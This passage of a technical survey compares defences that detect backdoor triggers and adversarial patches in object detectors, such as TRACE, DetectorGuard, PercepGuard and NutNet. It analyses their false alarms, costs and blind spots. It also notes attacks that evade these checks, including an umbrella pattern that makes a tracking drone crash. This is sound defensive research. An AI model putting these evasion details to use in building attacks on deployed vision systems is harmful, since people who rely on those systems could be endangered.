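The method raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a benign scene has a background variance of 0.04 and a foreground variance of 0.01. Its score is 0.5025 − 0.5100 = −0.0075. If a trigger adds a false person and lowers the background variance to 0.008, the score rises to 0.0005. If a trigger instead hides a person and raises the foreground variance to 0.09, the score is 0.0125. Since σ increases with t, a threshold of 0 produces an alert whenever the foreground variance exceeds the background variance. Zhang and colleagues suggest 0 for defenders who have no data for choosing a threshold, although there is no obvious reason why the two variances should be equal at the boundary between benign and attacked scenes.

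Using more backgrounds and more foreground rounds improved accuracy but increased the running time. Zhang and colleagues settled on 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds. With one query per copy and one for the original scene, this makes 81 queries per scene.

They tested TRACE on seven backdoor attacks. The table gives the average F1 score and AUROC for each target model.

| Target model | COCO: F1 | COCO: AUROC | PASCAL VOC: F1 | PASCAL VOC: AUROC |
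|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.895 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.843 | 0.849 | – | – |
| DETR | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.818 |

On synthetic traffic signs, TRACE reached an F1 of 0.899 and an AUROC of 0.914 with YOLOv5. The best competing method, Detector Cleanse, had an AUROC of 0.657 on COCO with YOLOv5, even though it assumes that the defender knows the details of the attack. TRACE did worst against a backdoor triggered by a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person together with an umbrella. Its AUROC against this backdoor was between 0.75 and 0.82 on COCO, probably because the scene contains no artificial pattern.

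Neither F1 nor AUROC gives the false-alarm rate at a threshold someone might use in practice. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alerts that are correct. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and benign scenes, an F1 of 0.88 could come from a detection rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 2%, or a detection rate of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 21%. A shop could perhaps tolerate the first combination but hardly the second. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag half of all benign scenes.

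TRACE needs publicly available pictures of backgrounds and objects, but no training data or knowledge of the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the defender as seeing only the target model's final decisions, but both measures use confidence scores, so TRACE would not work with a service that returns only boxes and labels.

### Why a test for triggers can miss a patch

TRACE and X-Detect query the target model in much the same way but draw opposite conclusions from the answers. TRACE treats unusual stability as a sign of a trigger. X-Detect assumes that a patch will lose its effect when the image changes. These invented confidence scores for the label on the original image show what follows:

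| Object and label | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched bottle, "wine" | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.009 |
| Bottle with a patch, "milk" | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.051 |
| Bottle with a trigger, "milk" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.0001 |

TRACE's background measure picks out the trigger easily, but it ranks the patched bottle as the least suspicious of the three because the detector's confidence varies most there. X-Detect's scene processing can catch the patched bottle, where the confidence in "milk" falls, but it misses the trigger. The detector still labels the bottle with the trigger "milk" in every copy, which matches the original label, so X-Detect raises no alert.

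Alerting on both extremes would in principle cover both attacks, but any unusually stable or unusually sensitive object in a benign scene would also set off a false alarm.

The two assumptions are also less reliable than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues found that triggers survive some corruptions but not others. A faint background leaves most of the trigger's pattern intact, whereas heavy noise may destroy it. Patches can be stable too. A printed patch has to work from several distances and in different light, so attackers often train it on varied copies of the scene. A more robust patch behaves more like a trigger when the scene is altered. All seven attacks in the TRACE experiments were backdoors, so the results don't measure how often TRACE would catch a patch.

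### Probes that react to a patch

Blurring or blending changes the scene in a general way, and the attack detector must then interpret the result. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a small picture, called a defensive patch, that is designed to produce a clear result. The paper makes two kinds of patch, the canary and the woodpecker.

A canary is a picture of something unlikely to be in the scene, such as a zebra, that the target model barely recognises. Suppose a man walks past a security camera wearing a patch on his chest designed to hide him. YOLOv8 normally discards boxes scoring below 0.25, and the patch lowers his score to 0.12. Feng and colleagues found that patches rarely erase an object completely, so they look for boxes scoring between 0.05 and the normal cut-off and paste the zebra on or beside them. If the target model then fails to find the zebra,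 something nearby is interfering with it, and the attack detector raises an alert.

A woodpecker, by contrast, is a patch of seemingly random colours that counteracts the attack, so that the target model again detects the person the attack had hidden. The attack detector raises an alert if the model detects a person in the altered copy whom it missed in the original. Plain black, grey or noisy squares in the same place did not restore the detection, so the effect comes from the woodpecker's pattern and not from covering up the adversarial patch.

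Feng and colleagues make both probes in the way that attackers make patches, by adjusting the pixels step by step to reduce a loss:

canary loss = 2 × L(benign) − L(attacked)

woodpecker loss = L(benign) + L(attacked)

For the canary, L is the target model's error in detecting the canary. Reducing the loss makes the canary easy to find in benign images and hard to find in attacked ones. The factor of 2 gives more weight to benign images, because a canary that is too fragile would cause constant false alarms. For the woodpecker, L is the error in detecting the real objects, which the model should find in both benign and attacked images.

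Each probe needs only one extra query, since all the canaries for a scene go into the same copy. In the combined mode, the attack detector runs the canary probe first and runs the woodpecker probe only if the model finds every canary. A scene with no low-scoring boxes counts as benign immediately. The total is therefore one to three queries.

Feng and colleagues' method leaves the target model unchanged, but building the probes as they did requires more than query access. Adjusting the pixels requires gradients from the target model, and the training images include patches that already fool that model. A defender could in principle optimise a probe through queries alone, as some attackers do with patches, but this would take many queries and might work less well. The probes are also specific to a model. The best canary measured 60 pixels across for YOLOv2 and 120 for Faster R-CNN. They are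 partly specific to the protected object too, and a canary trained to protect people lowered the F1 score for bicycles from 0.920 to 0.786. In daily use, the defender needs boxes with scores as low as 0.05, which a commercial service may well filter out.

The test set was large by the standards of this field, with 8,760 attacked images and 6,071 benign ones, and Feng and colleagues reported false alarms directly:

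| | Canary | Woodpecker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 4.9% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| F1 score | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.964 |

The two rows together imply a detection rate of about 80% for the woodpecker and more than 90% for the other two. The woodpecker may still be the better choice where attacks are rare, because it raises about a quarter as many false alarms as the combination.

These rates depend heavily on the scenes. The attack detector inserts a probe only when an image contains a low-scoring box around an object, and only 15.5% of the benign images did. If nearly all the false alarms came from those images, the canary raised a false alarm on about a third of the benign scenes in which it was used, and the woodpecker on about one in eleven. A camera over a busy pavement, where people often block each other, would produce far more low-scoring boxes than the test photographs, so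 its false-alarm rate could be higher.

Training the probes for a particular camera may reduce false alarms. For each of their indoor and outdoor locations, Feng and colleagues took 20 images, made attacked versions of them and trained new probes for YOLOv2. None of the three modes then raised a false alarm. This test was much smaller, but the approach suits a fixed camera, whose background hardly changes.

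On one graphics card, the combined mode took between 50 and 114 milliseconds per benign image, depending on the target model and dataset. That is close to the 100 milliseconds available per frame in traffic monitoring. Like other defences that only raise alerts, the probes leave clean AP unchanged. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues did not include either probe, so it offers no independent check on these figures.

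### Masking half the image at a time

A more direct way to neutralise a patch is to cover it up. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this without needing the patch's location, size or shape. It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image, and for each line it blacks out first one side of the image and then the other. This gives 120 masked copies, or 121 queries with the original. If any line misses the patch, one of that line's two copies hides the whole patch, and the target model may find the attacked object in what remains.

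The difficulty is that the model also finds every benign object again and again, often only in part. ObjectSeeker removes these duplicates by comparing each box from a masked copy with the boxes from the original image. It uses intersection over area:

IoA = area of overlap ÷ area of the masked copy's box

Suppose the detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around a pedestrian in the original image, and a masked copy shows only the pedestrian's top half. The new box on that copy is 100 by 100 and lies inside the old one. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.5, but the IoA, the fraction of the new box that the old one covers, is 1. ObjectSeeker discards any new box whose IoA with an old box of the same class is above 0.6. If a patch has hidden the pedestrian in the original image, there is no old box to match. ObjectSeeker then groups the overlapping new boxes, merges each group into one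 box and adds the merged boxes to the output.

ObjectSeeker thus repairs the output and never raises an alert. It works with query access, using boxes, labels and confidence scores, and needs no training, though Xiang and colleagues chose separate confidence cut-offs for each target model and dataset. With the YOLOR detector, AP50 on clean images fell from 94.3 to 92.9 for PASCAL VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 for COCO. The drops were similar with a second model. Part of the loss comes from half-visible objects that the model mislabels. If it labels half a motorbike as a bicycle, that label doesn't match the original box's label, and the wrong box may end up in the output.

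The method's main attraction is that, for a given object in a test image, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no patch of a certain size will hide it completely, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. They check that, for every possible position of the patch, some copy without the patch yields a box that will survive the removal of duplicates. For a square patch covering 1% of the image, this guarantee held for 58.9% of objects in PASCAL VOC when the patch was far from the object, but for only 18.0% when it could be on the object, as it usually is. The guarantee is also weak because it requires only that the final output cover some part of the object.

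Xiang and colleagues state that ObjectSeeker always has a false-alarm rate of zero because it raises no alerts. Feng and colleagues used it as an attack detector for comparison and report a rate of 28.2% on their benign images. The two figures are compatible, because Feng and colleagues presumably counted an alert whenever the masked copies revealed an object missing from the original output. Some of those extra objects may have been real ones that the target model missed, and a single extra box on a quarter of the images need not lower AP by much.

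The high rate also illustrates how each additional query raises the risk of a false alarm when any one copy can trigger an alert. With a 0.3% chance of a spurious box on each copy, 120 independent copies would produce at least one on 30% of benign scenes. Neighbouring masks are nearly identical, so the results are far from independent in practice, but more copies still raise the risk. Methods that combine results across copies, such as the summed confidence in X-Detect or the variance in TRACE, are less affected by a single odd result.

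ObjectSeeker helped in later tests, but less than newer defences did. Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch per scene, which reduced the AP50 for people to 32.2. ObjectSeeker raised it to 69.2, and NutNet, which needs far less computation, raised it to 87.4. The results for Faster R-CNN were similar.

### The cost of repeated queries

The number of queries per scene, including the one for the original image, differs widely between these methods:

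| Method | Queries per scene | What it needs besides boxes and labels |
|---|---|---|
| X-Detect, scene processing | 6 | confidence scores, benign scenes for choosing the alterations |
| TeCo (classifiers) | up to 76 | nothing |
| TRACE | 81 | confidence scores, public pictures |
| Canary and woodpecker | 1 to 3 | low-scoring boxes, gradients for building the probes |
| ObjectSeeker | 121 | confidence scores, validation images for choosing the cut-offs |

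Feng and colleagues use the target model's gradients to design one very informative query, so their method needs the fewest queries at run time but the most access to the model beforehand. TRACE and ObjectSeeker work without access to the model's internals and need many less informative queries.

TRACE's 81 queries may be acceptable for a shopping cart that checks one product at a time. At 10 milliseconds each on the shop's own hardware, they would take 0.8 seconds. But for a traffic camera with ten frames per second, TRACE would need 810 queries every second and ObjectSeeker 1,210. Feng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took between 1.4 and 5.0 seconds per benign image on a single graphics card.

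Xiang and colleagues reduced ObjectSeeker's delay by using fewer lines, smaller images and more graphics cards. With ten lines in each direction instead of 30, it took 771 milliseconds per image on one card and 117 milliseconds on eight. Halving the width of the images reduced the time on eight cards to 40 milliseconds and hardly affected the guarantee for distant patches, but this speed requires eight cards for one camera.

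Masking takes much more computation when a scene contains several patches. To cover two patches on opposite sides of an object, ObjectSeeker has to combine its masks in pairs, and 120 masks form up to 7,260 pairs. Xiang and colleagues tried pairs on only 200 images, with a smaller set of 40 masks. Zheng and colleagues consider the growth in computation with each added patch a serious obstacle to wider use.

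Xiang et al. and Feng et al. both suggest checking only some of the frames in a video. A patch on someone's shirt usually stays in view for several seconds, so one check per second would often be enough to catch it. For video at ten frames per second, that would mean 90% fewer checks. However, an attack could go unchecked for up to a second, which is harmless in a shop but might not be in a car.

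A defender can avoid more of these repeated checks when the threat is a backdoor, because the fault is in the model before any trigger appears. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method for inspecting the model instead of every scene, and tests it on 216 backdoored and 72 benign models. The method uses the boxes produced before non-maximum suppression, which a defender with ordinary query access cannot see. Inspecting the model also cannot replace scene-by-scene checks against adversarial patches, because a patch can fool a model that has nothing wrong with its training.

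## Checking detections against a second model, earlier frames or other objects

An attack detector doesn't need altered copies of a scene if it can compare the target model's boxes with other evidence. This evidence can come from a second model run on the same image, an object's movement over several frames, or the other objects in view. X-Detect, for example, compares a product with stored pictures. These checks use boxes that the target model has already returned, so they need only one query per scene.

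### How DetectorGuard finds a hidden object

A hiding attack leaves no box to examine, so *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) starts from the image. A separate classifier marks where objects probably are, and the attack detector checks for marked areas that have no box.

The classifier has to withstand the patch. In most image models, each internal feature depends on a large part of the image, so a single patch can disturb nearly all of them. Xiang and Mittal use BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on a square of only 33 × 33 pixels. Neighbouring squares are 8 pixels apart, and an image of 416 × 416 pixels yields a grid of 48 × 48 features. The number of features that a patch can affect in each direction is at most:

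⌈(p + r − 1) ÷ s⌉

Here p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the square, s is the spacing, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a patch 32 pixels wide, this gives (32 + 33 − 1) ÷ 8 = 8, so the patch can affect at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 2,304 grid positions.

Each position has a score for every class of object. Xiang and Mittal limit the damage further by replacing all negative scores with zero. A patch meant to hide an object can then reduce the scores at its 64 positions no lower than zero, so it can't cancel the evidence from the rest of the object.

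The classifier then slides a window of 8 × 8 positions across the grid, scores the contents of each window for every class, and adds those scores to all the positions inside the window. Each position keeps only its highest total for any object class, and counts as occupied if that total exceeds T × 64, where T is a threshold. Away from the edges, 64 windows cover each position, so their average score has to exceed T.

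In the last step, DetectorGuard compares the occupied positions with the target model's boxes and clears every position that falls inside a box. It then runs a clustering method called DBSCAN on the remaining positions. To start a cluster, DBSCAN needs at least 24 occupied positions within a radius of three grid steps. A circle of that radius holds only 29 positions, so the leftover area must be almost completely occupied. If DBSCAN finds a cluster, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise, it passes on the target model's boxes unchanged.

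Suppose a man with a patch on his chest stands beside a parked car, and the target model returns a box for the car but none for him. DetectorGuard's map marks the areas over both as occupied. DetectorGuard clears the area covered by the car's box, but the man's area remains, so it raises an alert.

### How the design protects benign scenes

Classifiers that withstand adversarial patches are less accurate than ordinary ones. Xiang and Mittal report a drop in accuracy of more than 20% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, for the best method of the time. Such a classifier would make a poor object detector, but DetectorGuard uses it in a way that makes most of its errors harmless.

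DetectorGuard can raise a false alarm if its classifier marks empty background as an object, since no detected box will cover it. The threshold removes weak evidence of this kind, and the clustering step ignores scattered points. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike doesn't cause a false alarm, because the map discards class labels. Neither does missing a real object, because DetectorGuard accepts the target model's detection when only that model finds it.

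This allows a high threshold. Raising the threshold makes the classifier mark less background as objects, which prevents false alarms. It also makes the classifier miss more objects, which does no harm in a benign scene, but in an attacked scene an object missing from the map is unprotected.

### What the certificate guarantees

For some objects, Xiang and Mittal can prove that no patch of a given size will hide them without an alert. They take a test image in which they know the object's true box and confirm that the target model finds the object when there is no patch. Then, for each allowed patch position, they set to zero all the scores that the patch could affect and recompute the map. If a large enough cluster remains inside the object's box every time, the guarantee holds for that object, because no real patch can leave less evidence than this. Any such patch will either trigger an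 alert or leave a box that covers at least part of the object.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But it covers only hiding attacks, and the main tests assume a single patch. Checking whether the guarantee applies to an object also requires the object's true bounding box, so this can be done for test images but not for a pedestrian in front of a camera in use.

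The rule for matching boxes to the map has another gap because it does not check which object a box belongs to. If a pedestrian stands in front of a bus, the bus's box can account for the evidence of both. A patch that hides the pedestrian from the detector might then raise no alert.

### Clean AP, false alarms and certified recall

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on PASCAL VOC, COCO and KITTI, a set of driving scenes. Certified recall is the share of all objects that have the guarantee, here against a patch 32 pixels wide. It depends on whether the patch is far from, near or on the object. The "perfect" model is hypothetical and returns exactly the true boxes on benign scenes. All figures are percentages.

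| Images | Target model | Clean AP50, undefended / defended | False-alarm rate | Certified recall, far / near / on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Perfect | 100 / 99.3 | 0.9 | 28.6 / 20.7 / 8.3 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLOv4 | 92.9 / 92.4 | 4.0 | 24.6 / 18.6 / 7.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 90.0 / 89.6 | 2.9 | 25.7 / 19.4 / 8.0 |
| COCO | Perfect | 100 / 99.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 / 7.0 / 2.2 |
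| COCO | YOLOv4 | 73.6 / 73.4 | 1.6 | 10.1 / 6.5 / 1.9 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 66.7 / 66.5 | 0.9 | 10.7 / 6.8 / 2.0 |
| KITTI | Perfect | 100 / 99.0 | 1.5 | 32.0 / 11.1 / 2.1 |
| KITTI | YOLOv4 | 93.1 / 92.4 | 1.7 | 30.6 / 10.9 / 2.1 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 89.9 / 89.1 | 1.4 | 31.6 / 11.0 / 2.1 |

DetectorGuard lowers clean AP by at most one point, even though Xiang and Mittal count every object in a falsely flagged image as missed. They do this because DetectorGuard returns no boxes when it raises an alert.

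The small loss of AP understates the false alarms. AP covers all confidence cut-offs, including low ones that let through many weak boxes, and these boxes provide most of the evidence on the map. The false-alarm rates apply to one cut-off, at which the target model finds 80% of the objects (60% on COCO). For YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, the 4.0% rate means about 200 false alarms in roughly 5,000 images. A stricter cut-off removes more boxes and raises the rate.

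Certified recall is low, especially when the patch is on the object, partly because many objects are tiny. In COCO, 44.5% of objects are smaller than the patch. For dogs in PASCAL VOC, which tend to fill more of the picture, certified recall reaches about 60% when the patch is nearby.

However, shrinking the patch from 32 pixels to 8 raises certified recall on PASCAL VOC by only 2.8 points when the patch is on the object, so the patch's size is not the main limit. Even when the patch is far from the object and barely affects the evidence for it, only 28.6% of objects have the guarantee with the perfect model. This suggests that the map leaves out most objects with or without an attack, and that these omissions partly explain DetectorGuard's low false-alarm rate.

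A lower threshold T keeps more objects on the map and raises certified recall, but it also keeps more stray background and causes more false alarms. A larger window gives the classifier more information but lets a patch affect more windows. Xiang and Mittal set T to 32 on PASCAL VOC to keep the false-alarm rate below 1% with the perfect model. They used 36 on COCO and 11 on KITTI, so a defender will probably need to choose T again when using DetectorGuard in new surroundings. The classifier also needs training images with labelled boxes, although the target model needs no changes.

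Certified recall is a minimum, because an object without the guarantee may still trigger an alert. A real patch seldom removes all the evidence it could remove. Xiang and Mittal tested actual patches on only three images, as an illustration, so there is no detection rate to compare with their false-alarm rates.

Zheng and colleagues tested both DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker against actual patches. With YOLOv3 as the target and one patch per scene, DetectorGuard's AP50 for people was 68.5, almost the same as ObjectSeeker's. A second patch lowered DetectorGuard's score by only 0.2 points. But because DetectorGuard doesn't add boxes, its score depends on how the benchmark counts images with an alert and can't be used as a detection rate.

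DetectorGuard's running time compares well with that of methods that query the target model repeatedly. Computing the map took 45 to 65 milliseconds per image. DetectorGuard adds little delay when it runs alongside the target model on two graphics cards, but the total time roughly doubles on a single card.

### Comparing an object's movement with its label

Earlier video frames provide evidence that a single image lacks. A patch may make the target model label a car as a person, but the car will usually still move like a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this mismatch in PercepGuard, an attack detector for self-driving cars and similar machines.

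PercepGuard needs a tracker, a program that links the boxes of the same object from frame to frame. Each box is four numbers, bᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, hᵢ, wᵢ), for the position of its centre, its height and its width. A small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and updates a running summary, assigns a class to the whole track:

c′ = argmax_k L_k(b₁, b₂, …, b_N)

L_k is the network's confidence that the track belongs to class k. PercepGuard raises an alert if c′ differs from the target model's label. It doesn't use pixels, so it works with query access and doesn't depend on how the attacker produced the wrong label.

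The network learns how the boxes around different objects are usually shaped and how they move. A person's box is usually tall and narrow and moves towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches, while the box of a car in front is wider and stays near the centre. Some of these patterns depend on where the videos were filmed. Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from the United States, where pedestrians appear more often on the right. They advise against using it in Britain without further training.

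On benign videos from BDD100K, PercepGuard had a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught 99.6% to 100% of patches that made the detector label cars as people, when the attacker did not try to evade it. Man and colleagues also mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck, or projected images onto the truck, and filmed it from a car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of these 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

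The 5% false alarm rate is per tracked object, so the rate per scene can be much higher. If errors were independent, a street with ten tracked objects would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. PercepGuard also repeats its check with each new frame, so a long track has many chances to cause a false alarm.

Man and colleagues report that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, are enough for a decision. But their videos had five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. A faster camera would capture much less movement in five frames, so the method might well need more frames or a retrained network.

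In videos from Carla, a driving simulator, the false-alarm rate was 8%. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's input left the rate at about 8% but helped against attackers who tried to evade the check. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 99% against such attackers, but the 5% comes from real videos without speed data, and the 99% from simulated videos with speed data, where the false-alarm rate was about 8%.

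PercepGuard did less well in an outside test by Feng and colleagues, who made 147 tracks of cars that YOLOv3 mislabelled as pedestrians. They measured an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard, slightly below the 0.812 to 0.834 of their own defensive patches. A detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give an F1 of about 0.97 in a test with equal numbers of attacked and benign tracks. Feng and colleagues say that such mislabelled tracks are hard to produce, and the test was small, so the gap may come partly from the way they made the tracks.

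### Matching objects with their parts

PercepGuard has nothing to classify if an attack removes the box. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap by adding a second model. It uses pose estimation to find the parts of objects, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. Pose estimation is a technique for locating body joints, which VOGUES extends to vehicles. VOGUES then pairs each set of parts with a tracked box.

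If an attack hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian's head and limbs have no box around them. If it relabels a car as a person, the box contains wheels instead of legs. VOGUES covers attacks on the tracker too, which can move a pedestrian's box to the side of the road while the pedestrian is still in front of the car. A recurrent network also checks that the parts move plausibly over time.

VOGUES caught 99.5% of digital attacks and 93.9% of physical ones when the attackers were unaware of it. Its false-alarm rate was 1.8% for driving and 3.0% for surveillance. Muller and colleagues also report an overall rate of 3.3%, which must include other tests because it is higher than both. These rates are better than PercepGuard's, but VOGUES must run several more networks on every frame.

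Language models can make similar comparisons without training for the task. In the 2024 study *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, a language model receives seven frames of data about the objects around a car. In one case, the data contain a stop sign for three frames and a speed limit sign after that, and the model identifies the change as inconsistent. The study's three examples of this kind don't give a false-alarm rate, and they all begin with unattacked frames, whereas a sticker on a real stop sign would be there from the start.

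The more recent *AD$^2$* (2026) compares images instead of boxes. It trains a classifier on images from three cameras with overlapping views and on successive frames, so that it can detect a disturbance in one view or one frame. This suits driving systems with several cameras, but a shop or a building with one camera per location could use only the comparison over time.

### Checking whether the objects belong together

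A single photograph often contains several objects, and their labels can be checked against each other because some combinations are much more common than others. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, trained a language model to judge whether the labels in a scene fit together.

Yin and colleagues' method, SCENE-BERT, divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each box into a "word" made up of its label and the cell that contains its centre. With COCO's 80 classes, the vocabulary has 720 words. The words for one image form a sentence. The model is a version of BERT trained to predict missing words in sentences made from the correct labels of ordinary photographs.

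To check a scene, SCENE-BERT removes one word at a time and predicts it from the others. The consistency score of the scene is the lowest confidence for any of its words:

consistency = min over i of f(wᵢ, given all the other words)

SCENE-BERT raises an alert when a scene's score falls below a threshold. In an invented example, a kitchen contains an oven (0.41), a refrigerator (0.35), a sink (0.38) and a train (0.001), so the scene gets the lowest of these scores, 0.001. SCENE-BERT needs only boxes and labels, not confidence scores or the image, and it works with a new target model without retraining as long as the classes stay the same.

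Yin and colleagues made up to 10,000 attacks of each type by adding faint noise to whole images. They report AUROC but no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold:

| Images | Target model | Altering | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

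If the scores of benign and attacked scenes followed two normal distributions with the same spread, a check with an AUROC of 0.88 would catch only about half the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The real scores may be distributed differently, but a check with this AUROC would probably still miss many attacks or raise false alarms on many benign scenes.

For hiding attacks on COCO, SCENE-BERT is hardly better than guessing. A COCO image contains 7.7 objects on average, and when one disappears, the rest usually still fit together. SCEME, an earlier method by the same group, reached 0.95 for hiding attacks on PASCAL VOC, compared with SCENE-BERT's 0.74. But SCEME needs access to the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so a defender with only query access can't use it.

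The tests left out images with a single object, which have no relationships to check. That would exclude the shopping cart when bottles are added one at a time. Even with several products in view, the check would help little, since milk is as plausible as wine among groceries.

### False alarms from ordinary mistakes

Like X-Detect, all these checks raise a false alarm when the target model makes an ordinary mistake and the second source correctly disagrees.

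DetectorGuard's results give a rough estimate of this effect. On PASCAL VOC, the false-alarm rate was 0.9% with the perfect model, which never misses a benign object. Those alarms must come from errors in the map. With YOLOv4 and the same map, the rate was 4.0%, so about three quarters of the alarms arose because YOLOv4 returned too few boxes. With Faster R-CNN, the share was about two thirds.

COCO and KITTI don't show the same pattern. With Faster R-CNN, the false-alarm rate on COCO was 0.9%, slightly lower than the 1.2% with a perfect model. This is probably because a real target model also returns wrong boxes, which can happen to cover background that the classifier has marked by mistake. A target model that tends to miss objects therefore causes more alarms in DetectorGuard, while one that tends to report objects that aren't there sometimes causes fewer.

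Conditions at the camera affect the false-alarm rate in the same way. Suppose a target model misses an object in 4% of scenes by day and 20% at night, and the second source finds half of the missed objects. The false-alarm rate from these misses rises from 2% to 10%, with no change to the attack detector. If the second source also misses more objects in the dark, the rate rises less, but the check is also less likely to catch a real attack.

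The second source can cause false alarms of its own. PercepGuard's false-alarm rate rose to 17% when Man and colleagues trained it only on simulated driving and tested it on real videos. They attribute the 8% rate on simulated videos to the target model, which was trained on real photographs and was less accurate on computer-generated ones. SCENE-BERT can flag scenes that are real but unusual. A bicycle in a kitchen may score as low as a train, and one low-scoring object is enough to flag the whole scene, as with TRACE's background measure.

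Some of these alarms are useful, but it is dangerous to treat an alarm as proof of an attack and discard the detection. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the car's planning software instead of telling it to ignore the object.

### Attack goals that each check misses

The checks differ most in the kinds of attack that they can catch at all:

| Check | Hiding | Altering | Appearing |
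|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | yes, if the object is on the map | no | no |
| PercepGuard | no | yes | only if the movement doesn't fit the label |
| VOGUES | yes | yes | no |
| SCENE-BERT | weakly | only if the new label doesn't fit the scene | only if the new object doesn't fit the scene |

DetectorGuard misses some attacks because of the rules that keep its false-alarm rate low. It ignores labels, so it raises no alarm when a bottle of wine is labelled "milk". It also accepts the target model's output when the map is empty, so it misses invented objects. Xiang and Mittal suggest classifying the contents of every box again with a patch-resistant classifier, but they didn't test this, and it would cause false alarms when the classifier confused similar classes.

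SCENE-BERT misses a bus relabelled as a car, because both belong on a street. Yin and colleagues argue that such changes matter less, since a self-driving car would avoid a collision with either. This is reasonable for traffic but not for a shop, where an attacker gains by swapping one plausible product for another. VOGUES misses appearing attacks because a convincing picture of a person also has a head and limbs.

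An attacker may also change only the position or size of a box, leaving every object and label in place. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly so that a self-driving car wrongly predicts where another vehicle will go. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes, fewer than it would normally flag by mistake if there were no attack. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used an umbrella printed with a pattern that gradually shrinks the box around the person a drone is following. The drone moves closer to compensate, until someone can catch it with a net or it crashes. The researchers designed the pattern to change the box smoothly enough to pass checks on consistency over time.

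## Finding and erasing patches from the image alone

Many defences search for the patch itself by looking for a region that doesn't fit the rest of the image, without comparing the target model's outputs with other evidence. Locating the region takes at most one query. The defence can then raise an alert, or cover the region and send the altered image to the target model, which may now detect a pedestrian that the patch had hidden.

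Covering a suspected patch keeps the system working during an attack, but on a benign scene the defence could wrongly flag a patterned coat as a patch and cover part of the person wearing it.

### Four ways to locate a patch

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC, one of the two rival methods in the shopping cart test. SAC uses a segmentation network that marks every pixel it classifies as part of a patch. Liu and colleagues trained the network first on 55,000 attacked images per dataset, then on patches designed to fool the network itself. The second stage also included benign images, for which the correct mask is empty, which discourages false alarms.

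The network may mark only part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. It tries squares of several sizes at every position and covers any square that differs from the network's marks by no more than a set fraction of its area. Suppose a square patch has 10,000 pixels, and the network marks 8,500 of them and 300 pixels outside it. The marks and the patch differ by 1,800 pixels, or 18% of the patch's area, so with a limit of 20%, SAC would cover the whole patch. To catch patches that aren't square, SAC also covers everything the network marked, including any stray marks on a benign scene. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 was 49.0 with or without SAC. Patches 100 pixels wide lowered it to 14.4 without SAC and 45.0 with it.

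NAPGuard (2024) is a separately trained object detector that returns a box and a confidence score for each patch it finds. It targets naturalistic patches, which look like a dog or a flower. Its training set, GAP, has 9,266 images with 25 types of patch. NAPGuard does less well on images unlike those it was trained on. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its AP50 for finding patches was 99.5 on the Inria photographs but 43 to 58 on four sets of high-resolution images, where it often drew boxes too small or missed the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) reports a related effect in classifiers that separate patched images from clean ones. The image features that worked best for patches from the training set were not the ones that worked best for new patches.

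NutNet (2024) needs no examples of patches. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. NutNet's designers trained the autoencoder to rebuild only ordinary images. NutNet splits each scene into blocks and covers in grey those that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, since they probably contain a patch. It can also cover a harmless but unusual texture for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues report that NutNet takes about 71 milliseconds per image.

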